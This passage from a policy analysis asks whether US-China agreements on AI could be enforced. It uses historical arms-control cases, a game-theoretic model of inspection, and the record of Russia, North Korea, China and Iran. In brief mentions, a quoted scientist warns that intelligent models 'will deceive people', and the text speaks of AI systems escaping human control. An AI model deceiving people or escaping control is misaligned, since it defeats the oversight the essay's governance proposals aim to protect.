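Russia has made nuclear threats over Ukraine but has not carried them out. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, in *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons*, considers the taboo against using nuclear weapons central to Russia's reputation and its image of itself as a great power, as norm theory would predict. But it also judges that a nuclear strike would achieve little on the battlefield. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, counts the absence of nuclear use as a success of the Western response. All three explanations predict restraint,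 so Russia's restraint so far cannot show which is right.

### Shared definitions

In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable effects. Tannenwald argues that this category helped set nuclear weapons apart from conventional ones. The definition didn't ban any weapons, but it gave diplomats a common way to argue about how to classify them.

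The equivalent for AI would be Chinese regulators or army lawyers using definitions they had agreed with foreigners. Chinese experts already borrow some. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has proposed organising talks between Beijing and Washington around these categories. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, also sorts risks into categories and matches them with countermeasures, according to China Daily, a state newspaper.

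Officials can adopt a norm's vocabulary without changing their behavior, so Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish between the two. The United States showed that it recognized a norm against landmines when it explained why it still needed them in Korea, but it kept using them. Chinese documents about losing control of AI are evidence that the idea has reached Beijing. Evidence of constraint would be a Chinese company delaying a model or the army giving up a weapon, and no such case is publicly known.

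### Reputation among developing countries

A ruler who does not answer to voters may still want export customers and support at the UN. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments to adopt new norms most eagerly when they feel insecure about their international standing, and China works hard at its standing in AI. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), Xi Jinping gave the keynote at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended. Chinese and British academics chaired the 2025 launch of AIR Net, a research network on AI governance, at a meeting of a science alliance for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

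A reputation for recklessness may not lose Beijing much of this goodwill, because its partners seem to care more about building their own AI capacity than about safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, governments put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. China can meet that demand by supplying models and equipment, without limiting what it does itself. It can also sell surveillance systems to governments that want them.

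The incentive would be stronger if buyers made independent safety tests a condition of using Chinese models. It would still be weak for North Korea and Iran, which are already under heavy sanctions and have less reputation to protect.

### Links between scientists

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and warn the world about nuclear weapons. The first conference took place two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave the series its name. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels treats Pugwash as the precedent for today's meetings of Chinese and Western AI researchers.

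Contacts of this kind can matter in an authoritarian state because scientists there may be able to influence a minister even when they cannot campaign in public. Historians often credit Soviet participants with relaying to their government the American argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet leaders at first rejected this argument, but in 1972 they accepted the ABM Treaty, which limited such defences. But Moscow controlled which scientists could travel, and it also had reason to fear that American defences would be better than its own.

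The closest present equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, founded it in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement on red lines for AI, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that scientific and governmental coordination helped avert nuclear war.

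The group held its fifth meeting in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the group's warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories asked governments to commit to coordinated prevention.

Some of the Chinese participants hold positions close to the state. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, lists Yao among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, and quotes his warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Xue Lan of Tsinghua, another of the institute's leaders, joined American scholars at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026 to warn of existential risks, according to *US and Chinese Scholars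 Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue and Yao also sat on the steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, whose contributors did not speak for their institutions.

These links give Chinese officials a direct source of advice, but it is hard to find a decision they changed. Xiao writes that expert groups have already discussed many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacle now is political. Beijing can also let its scientists sign statements abroad because the signatures commit it to nothing. The early Pugwash meetings didn't bind governments either, so a lack of visible results after three years doesn't prove the dialogues will fail. But AI is developing much faster than nuclear arsenals did, which leaves less time for advice to reach senior leaders.

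### Technical standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency where governments and companies agree on technical standards, such as how networks connect. Its standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, but they can affect an authoritarian state through trade. Suppose the ITU adopted a standard limiting how long cameras may store images of faces, and buyers in Brazil and Kenya insisted on it. A Chinese manufacturer would have to build in the limit to sell to them, and might then use the same design at home.

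Chinese companies have also tried to shape international norms themselves. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Developing countries are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards as policy, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, and Segal (2019), in *Cyber Week Review*, writes that the companies hoped to open new markets there. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that human rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties.

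Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) describes a long and systematic Chinese effort to obtain standards that reflect how Chinese products already work. If a standard describes the cameras Dahua already sells, Dahua can comply without changing anything, while foreign competitors would have to adjust. Chinese companies would lose a little freedom because they would have to keep their products compatible with a published design, but Chinese police could still watch whomever they chose. In this case, the ITU gave China a chance to shape the rules and hardly limited its conduct.

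The 2019 reports cover proposals, so they are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what any adopted standard achieved. Standards for testing frontier models could also turn out differently if Chinese and Western engineers wrote them together before either side's practices were fixed. Much depends on who takes part, because committee work is slow and technical, and a company that sells cameras has more reason to send engineers than a human rights group does.

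### Soft texts that become treaties

Chayes and Chayes defend weak first agreements because governments sometimes build on them. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required its members only to cooperate, within their means, on research, information and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by the same date.

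European governments followed a similar path on air pollution, from a general convention in 1979 to a protocol on sulphur in 1985. The Soviet Union joined both. But the protocol let countries choose between a 30 percent cut in their total emissions and a 30 percent cut in only the emissions that crossed their borders, and the second option suited a country as large as the Soviet Union.

A nonbinding agreement can also give citizens a standard to hold their government to. The Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included human rights provisions but was not legally binding. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague cited it against their governments, which jailed many of them. Chayes and Chayes nevertheless consider human rights agreements of this kind an important catalyst of the 1980s revolutions in Eastern Europe.

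Today's authoritarian rulers know this history. When Chinese writers and lawyers modelled their Charter 08 on Charter 77, a Czechoslovak appeal that had cited the Helsinki Accords, the Chinese government sentenced Liu Xiaobo, a leading drafter, to eleven years in prison. Chinese citizens could use an AI declaration that mentions privacy in the same way only if they were free to invoke it.

The AI texts so far resemble the ozone convention of 1985. *AI Safety in China #13* describes the UN General Assembly's non-binding AI resolution of 2024 as the minimum that all countries agree on and a basis for later negotiations. The American and Chinese statements on keeping nuclear weapons under human control could be a similar starting point. But the Bletchley Declaration has not led to a binding limit in three years, whereas the ozone convention led to its first in two. The ozone negotiators also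 had practical advantages. Scientists had come to agree on the cause of the damage, industry was developing substitutes, and the treaty came to offer poorer members money while restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

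## The case that interests and inspection matter more than the meeting

On a third view, rival states keep an agreed limit if it serves their interests and each can check that the other is complying, whether or not they are democracies. A meeting helps only by arranging a limit that meets these conditions. Keeping the ozone treaty, for example, served most governments' interests better than staying out of it.

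The idea goes back at least to the Cold War. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) links cooperation between states to their payoffs, how much they value future dealings, and whether each can tell if the others are cooperating.

### When an agreement enforces itself

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party complies because it would lose more than it gained by cheating. Downs and colleagues calculated how long a punishment must last to deter cheating, but their formula assumes that the other parties notice the breach. Adding the chance of detection to the formula shows how much inspection an agreement needs.

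Suppose the United States and China agree to cap their training runs. Each year, a state gets a payoff of *c* if both keep the cap, *d* if it cheats undetected while the other holds back, and *n* once the agreement has collapsed and both are racing. Cheating gives the highest payoff and racing the lowest, so *d* > *c* > *n*. Each year, the other side has a probability *p* of detecting a breach. If it does, the agreement ends permanently the following year. As before, leaders multiply payoffs by the discount factor *δ* for each year of delay.

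A year of cheating gains the state *d* − *c*. Detection then costs it *c* − *n* in every later year, and with discounting those losses add up to *δ*(*c* − *n*)/(1 − *δ*). Because detection happens only with probability *p*, the state multiplies the loss by *p* before comparing it with the gain. Restraint therefore holds when

*p* ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*d* − *c*) / (*δ*(*c* − *n*))

Suppose *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *n* = 1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such payoffs for AI. A state then gains 2 a year by cheating and loses 2 a year after a collapse. If *δ* is 0.9, the later losses add up to 18, so a detection chance of one in nine, or about 0.11, is enough to deter cheating. If *δ* is 0.5, they add up to 2, and inspectors would have to catch every breach (*p* = 1). If *δ* is lower still, even perfect inspection would not deter cheating.

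The terms of the agreement matter too. A cap that froze China some months behind the United States might be worth only 2 a year to Beijing instead of 3. With *δ* at 0.9, the detection chance needed to keep China in the agreement would then triple to 0.33. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds the same pattern in a related model, where an even deal between equally powerful states is easier to enforce than a lopsided one.

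Fearon measures inspection by how long a cheat gains from a breach before the other side detects it and responds. With the original payoffs, his condition allows a delay of almost seven years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year and about one year at 70 percent.

Responding to violations matters as much as detecting them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, writes that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If American inspectors had a 20 percent chance of catching a breach, but Washington acted on only half of those they caught, the effective *p* would be 0.1, slightly too low to sustain the agreement in the example above.

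### When leaders expect the race to end soon

The weight *δ* depends on both leaders' patience and whether they expect there to be a next round. Suppose they would give next year a weight of 0.95, but they see a 20 percent chance each year that somebody will win the AI race and put an end to any punishment. Their effective *δ* is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and the chance of detection needed to deter them from cheating rises from about 0.05 to 0.32. If they put the chance of a decisive win at 50 percent, *δ* drops below 0.5 and no inspection is good enough. The belief has this effect even if it is wrong. The calculation also leaves out the winner's prize, which would make cheating more tempting.

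Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that even the winner would be better off without a race, so *d* would be lower than *c*, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that a race for a decisive military advantage could provoke an attack by a rival, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race only 1. Inspection would then serve to reassure both sides, and it could do so even if it were far from perfect.

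Whether leaders see the situation this way depends on their estimates. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, an American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Better information about China's plans could change its decision, but so could a small error in either estimate.

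Caring about the future doesn't always favour restraint either. Tingley, a political scientist at Harvard, shows that a side that expects to lose bargaining power soon has more reason to fight now the more it values the future. A Chinese government that expected to fall permanently behind could therefore be dangerous even if it cared about the long term.

### Why inspection can endanger the country inspected

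If inspection can make agreements hold, the rarity of arms control needs explaining. Most of the $2.7 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces in 2016 was not subject to agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. In their model, two rivals would always reach a deal if inspection revealed only whether they were complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

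A real inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs inspections thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose any inspection able to catch more than 40 percent of breaches would reveal too much. In the example with *δ* at 0.9, a detection rate between 11 and 40 percent would satisfy both sides. If *δ* fell to 0.7, deterrence would require a rate of 43 percent, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

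Coe and Vaynman expect three outcomes. If spies and satellites can detect enough on their own, states will sign a deal without inspections. If states need inspectors, but the inspectors would see little of military value, states will agree to let them in. Otherwise there will be no deal.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, which Washington read as a sign of hidden weapons. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show officials worrying that inspections would threaten the regime's security. Their fear was justified because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate it without learning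 how to reach him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this security risk, inspections would have reassured Washington and prevented the 2003 war. That seems too strong, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended and Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone.

Democracies have refused inspectors for similar reasons. In 1932 the British Admiralty feared that inspections would show that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". The great powers of the time never agreed to limit armies or air forces, but they did limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. Spies could miss an extra 3,000 tons on an aircraft carrier, but they could not miss a whole additional carrier.

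Careful design can ease the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors look for Soviet intermediate-range missiles anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such visits to its own plants. It later proposed monitoring a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union also decided that inspections would harm it less than it had thought, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

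Regime type matters even on a view that tries to leave it out, because it affects how much inspections reveal. Inspectors learn little that outsiders don't already know in a country with a free press and civilian-owned factories, but the same visit could expose corruption, weak units or dissent among officers in a country where the government censors the news and the army runs the plants. Rivals would want more inspection of North Korea than of Britain, and North Korea's rulers would risk more by allowing it, so agreements with closed states should be harder to reach.

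The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how often fear of exposure, rather than a wish to win, prevented a deal. Fearon's account of the 1950s gives more weight to the wish to win, a motive that better inspection would not have removed. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return.

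AI companies and armies also have plenty to hide. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who visit a data centre to confirm how much compute it holds could also learn what security systems protect it. Researchers are looking for checks that would avoid such leaks, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several that rely on security features in the hardware.

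### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Almost every weapon has some civilian counterpart, but this complicates inspection more for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

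| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | Warships, aircraft. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, but states can accept them. | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology. A "dead zone" where agreements mostly fail. |

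A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so outsiders need to look inside. But inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and many governments have let them in. Biological weapons are the one exception in the dead zone, where inspection is needed but would reveal too much else. A treaty bans them, but it has no working system of verification.

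Technologies can also move between categories. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this change, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the differences between missiles and space rockets, and both probably helped.

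Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In 1967 American officials were confident that their intelligence services could recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit, so the treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit included no verification procedure. In the following decade, both countries built craft that could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the United States refused. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without a ban.

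The pattern is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded the technologies, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. They also set aside other influences on arms control, such as the balance of power, to isolate the effect of technology.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, and conclude that this will obstruct controls on military AI even where governments want them. Chang Guang Satellite Technology, for example, trained a system to recognise military objects, but very similar software could count cargo ships for an insurer. An inspector might have to examine the code and training data to tell the two apart. Yet armies and companies are putting AI into so many other systems that even a limited inspection could reveal something about those as well.

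Katzke and Futerman accept that general limits on AI are unlikely to work, but they think limits on a project to build superintelligence could. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it has not been built. Governments could also train these systems away from the computers that run their military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less hardware. They give less weight to the difficulty of telling a dangerous project from a new commercial product. Inspectors would have to do this because the companies able to build superintelligence use their largest data centres for commercial models.

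For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit use rather than possession. Other states can see that a cyberattack has shut down a hospital without inspecting any code. But they can respond only after the damage, which is little use against a system that might escape control. Some conduct also leaves few traces. A drone's wreckage can show what the drone was capable of, but it can hardly show whether a person approved a particular strike.

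### Whose interests, and where they come from

The formula for self-enforcement treats a state as a single decision-maker with known payoffs. Fearon points out that choosing these payoffs is so difficult and controversial that it makes up most of the explanation. When a government breaks an agreement, an analyst can always say afterwards that the government must have been better off cheating. To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate the payoffs in advance, for instance from weapons budgets.

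Interests also differ within a government. A cap on training runs might suit Chinese leaders who worry about losing control of AI, but harm the companies and military units that want better models. During the missile talks of the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and began proposing inspections themselves. The military secrets had not changed much, but political leaders were now judging their value instead of the generals. A single government can also want several things from one treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together in the ABM Treaty of 1972.

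The formula does not explain how a government comes to value restraint, but research on norms can help explain it. If Chinese scientists persuaded the Politburo that an uncontrolled AI would threaten the Party's own rule, secret development would look less attractive. If this lowered *d* from 5 to 4 in the example, the necessary detection chance would fall by nearly half, from 0.11 to about 0.06.

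### What meetings can still do

Even if interests and inspection decide whether an agreement holds, governments still have to negotiate its terms. Fearon notes that many different treaties could leave both sides better off than none, and that governments have to settle on one before they can enforce it. Expecting a deal to last for decades can make this harder, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for six years about a complete ban on nuclear tests, largely over on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for banning the tests that each could detect from a distance and respond to with tests of its own.

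Meetings can speed up such bargaining if they impose a real deadline. In 1967, trade negotiators made their key concessions only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Fearon finds that the deadlines the negotiators set for themselves were largely useless. An AI summit puts little pressure on anyone to concede if another will follow within a year or so. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also cautions that the technical problems of verification get much of the attention, although adversaries first need a reason to negotiate.

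Negotiators also have to define a breach in terms that inspectors can check, such as a number of chips. The Bletchley Declaration has no such terms, which is consistent with Fearon's argument. When governments doubt that they can check compliance, he expects them to avoid bargaining, sign vague texts for political purposes, or discuss how to make checking possible.

Only the last of these does much to prepare for a later agreement, and rivals can begin it before they trust each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers ways to confirm how much compute a training run used. American and Chinese engineers could probably develop these together without helping either country build more capable models.

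## How authoritarian states have treated past arms control agreements

Arms control offers the best test of these three views because the Soviet Union, Russia, North Korea, Iran and China have made promises about weapons over decades. For each case, this section describes what the state promised, how others could check, what the state did, and what followed.

Much of the public evidence of cheating comes from the U.S. government, which is a party to most of the disputes. The State Department's annual *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) draws partly on secret intelligence and separates violations from "compliance concerns", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. A Russian spokeswoman called the 2021 edition "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.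 The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the 2020 edition offered little evidence. The charges are most convincing where the accused government later admitted them or an international agency confirmed them.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins beyond what peaceful purposes justify, and to destroy any weapons they already have. The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

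The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but secretly expanded its bioweapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that they began to offer a few more details only about a decade later. The United States included the programme in a January 1984 report on Soviet violations, but the programme continued. Outsiders learned how large it was mainly from scientists who defected, the first of them in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

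Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, partly because Moscow would not open its military sites. The U.S. State Department assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme and still runs an offensive one. It cites costly renovations at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad and Russian declarations that have never mentioned the Defence Ministry's sites. Moscow denies the charge. The convention allows defensive research, so a renovated virus laboratory proves little by itself, and the public evidence for a current offensive programme is much weaker than for the Soviet one.

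The other three states, North Korea, China and Iran, belong to the same convention. North Korea joined in 1987, and the State Department says it has a national programme to make biological weapons. In its only voluntary declaration, filed in 1990, North Korea said it had nothing to report. China joined in 1984, when, according to the United States, it still had a biological weapons programme. Its yearly declarations have never mentioned that programme, and the United States says it cannot tell whether China destroyed what it had. American analysts find it hard to distinguish Iran's permitted medical research from prohibited work. After fifty years of the convention, the United States accuses two of the four governments of violating it and cannot establish whether the other two comply.

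Democracies helped keep inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so the ban required little change from it, but in 2001 it rejected a draft protocol on inspections, partly because it feared they could expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies and its defensive research.

### The INF Treaty

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to give up 1,846 missile systems and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

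The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty provided for five types of inspection, including visits to count missiles and to watch crews destroy them. The U.S. Department of Defense recounts that Soviet negotiators had accepted much of this in principle by July 1987, only months after Washington proposed it. The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency to do the work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports that the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991.

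The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after thirteen years. By the American account, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. It first fired the missile to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look lawful on its own. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of several others, including placing missile defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

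Longer inspections might not have detected the 9M729, Russia's new cruise missile. American inspectors permanently monitored only one Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, which made ballistic missiles, and Russia developed the 9M729 elsewhere. But the inspected part of the treaty produced one of the largest verified arms cuts of the Cold War, and the known breach came after the inspectors had left.

Five years of U.S. complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Both countries suspended it on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed six months later. The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* objected that the United States had given up its legal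 and political means of pressing Russia to comply. The United States also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned type. Within weeks after the treaty lapsed, the United States tested such a missile, and in November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The speed of these developments suggests that the treaty had been restraining both countries, even though Russia was violating it.

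### New START

Russia complied with New START during the years when it was violating the INF Treaty. The Washington Times (2020) quoted the American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, as saying that New START was the only positive finding on Russia in that year's compliance report. He also called Russia's overall record "abysmal", so he was not trying to flatter Moscow. A year later the State Department again certified that Russia was complying with New START, though it had some unspecified questions about how Russia was implementing the treaty.

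Russia wanted to escape the INF Treaty more than New START. Medium-range missiles let it threaten targets across Europe and Asia in a way its neighbours could not match. New START's warhead limit, by contrast, was easy for Russia to meet at first. In the first exchange of data, in 2011, Russia reported 1,537 deployed warheads, already under the limit of 1,550, while the United States reported 1,800. Russia also gained the right to inspect an American arsenal that was then larger than its own. Inspections alone therefore do not explain Russia's compliance with New START.

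After more than 300 visits, the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) says he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Russia ended its data exchanges but said it would stay within the main limits.

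Washington responded by withholding its own data and notifications, revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, and ending the sharing of measurements from missile test flights. It too kept to the treaty's limits, and it continued to notify Moscow of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The exchange fits the idea that parties can enforce a treaty by matching each other's steps, but it did not restore the inspections Washington needed to be sure of Russia's warhead total. In its report on the treaty for 2024, the State Department judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of the year.

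Russia had already damaged New START by ending verification. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called for a better one instead of an extension. His administration complained that the old limits did not cover parts of Russia's arsenal or include China at all (Washington Times, 2026). On 11 February, Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. There was talk of an informal deal, but an American official said he knew of none, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the Kremlin was still complaining in late September that talks on a replacement were overdue.

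### Russia's chemical weapons

Russia ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The convention bans the weapons outright, requires members to declare and destroy their stocks, and assigns verification to a permanent agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stock in the world.

OPCW inspectors watched Russia destroy its declared chemical weapons at seven sites, and the United States and other countries paid for part of the work. Russia missed its deadlines but finished in September 2017. The United States, which had declared a smaller stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023, according to the U.S. State Department.

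Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, a type of agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 a Novichok almost killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Siberia. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the type of poison in both cases. Russia denied involvement in both attacks and has never declared a Novichok programme.

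Inspectors had verified what Russia declared. To look for undeclared agents, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member country, but no government asked for one in Russia after Salisbury. A search would have been difficult anyway, because a few grams of Novichok are enough for a murder and a laboratory almost anywhere could make them.

Governments responded mainly outside the convention's inspection system. Western countries expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. In 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichoks to the list of chemicals they must declare, but the attack on Navalny followed the next year. The State Department's report for 2021 found that Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar had failed to keep their commitments under the convention (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance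 Concerns*, 2022). In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council. Even so, the convention eliminated some 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents that Russia could otherwise have kept for a war.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. North Korea joined in 1985, under Soviet pressure and in the hope of getting Soviet reactors, but did not let inspectors in until 1992.

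The inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and in March 1993 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The inspectors had found the discrepancy within about a year, but the agency had no power to force North Korea to give them access to the sites.

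In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors living at the Yongbyon nuclear site confirmed the freeze, which lasted eight years. Meanwhile, North Korea was working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, at places the inspectors didn't visit. The United States confronted it about the enrichment in 2002 and stopped the oil, by which time the promised reactors were years behind schedule. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the NPT in January 2003, the only state to have done so.

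According to the U.S. State Department, North Korea was already violating the treaty when it left. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In its sixth test, in September 2017, it detonated what it called a thermonuclear weapon, and it had not tested again as of the department's April 2025 report. Kim Jong Un has since shown off two enrichment plants.

The Security Council responded to North Korea's nuclear tests with sanctions, and China and Russia voted for them. From 2009 a panel of experts reported on how well governments were applying the sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while China abstained. By then Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine. The sanctions ban this trade, and the panel had been examining it. The sanctions remain in force, but UN monitoring of them has effectively ended. The United States and ten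 other countries set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority and doesn't include Russia or China.

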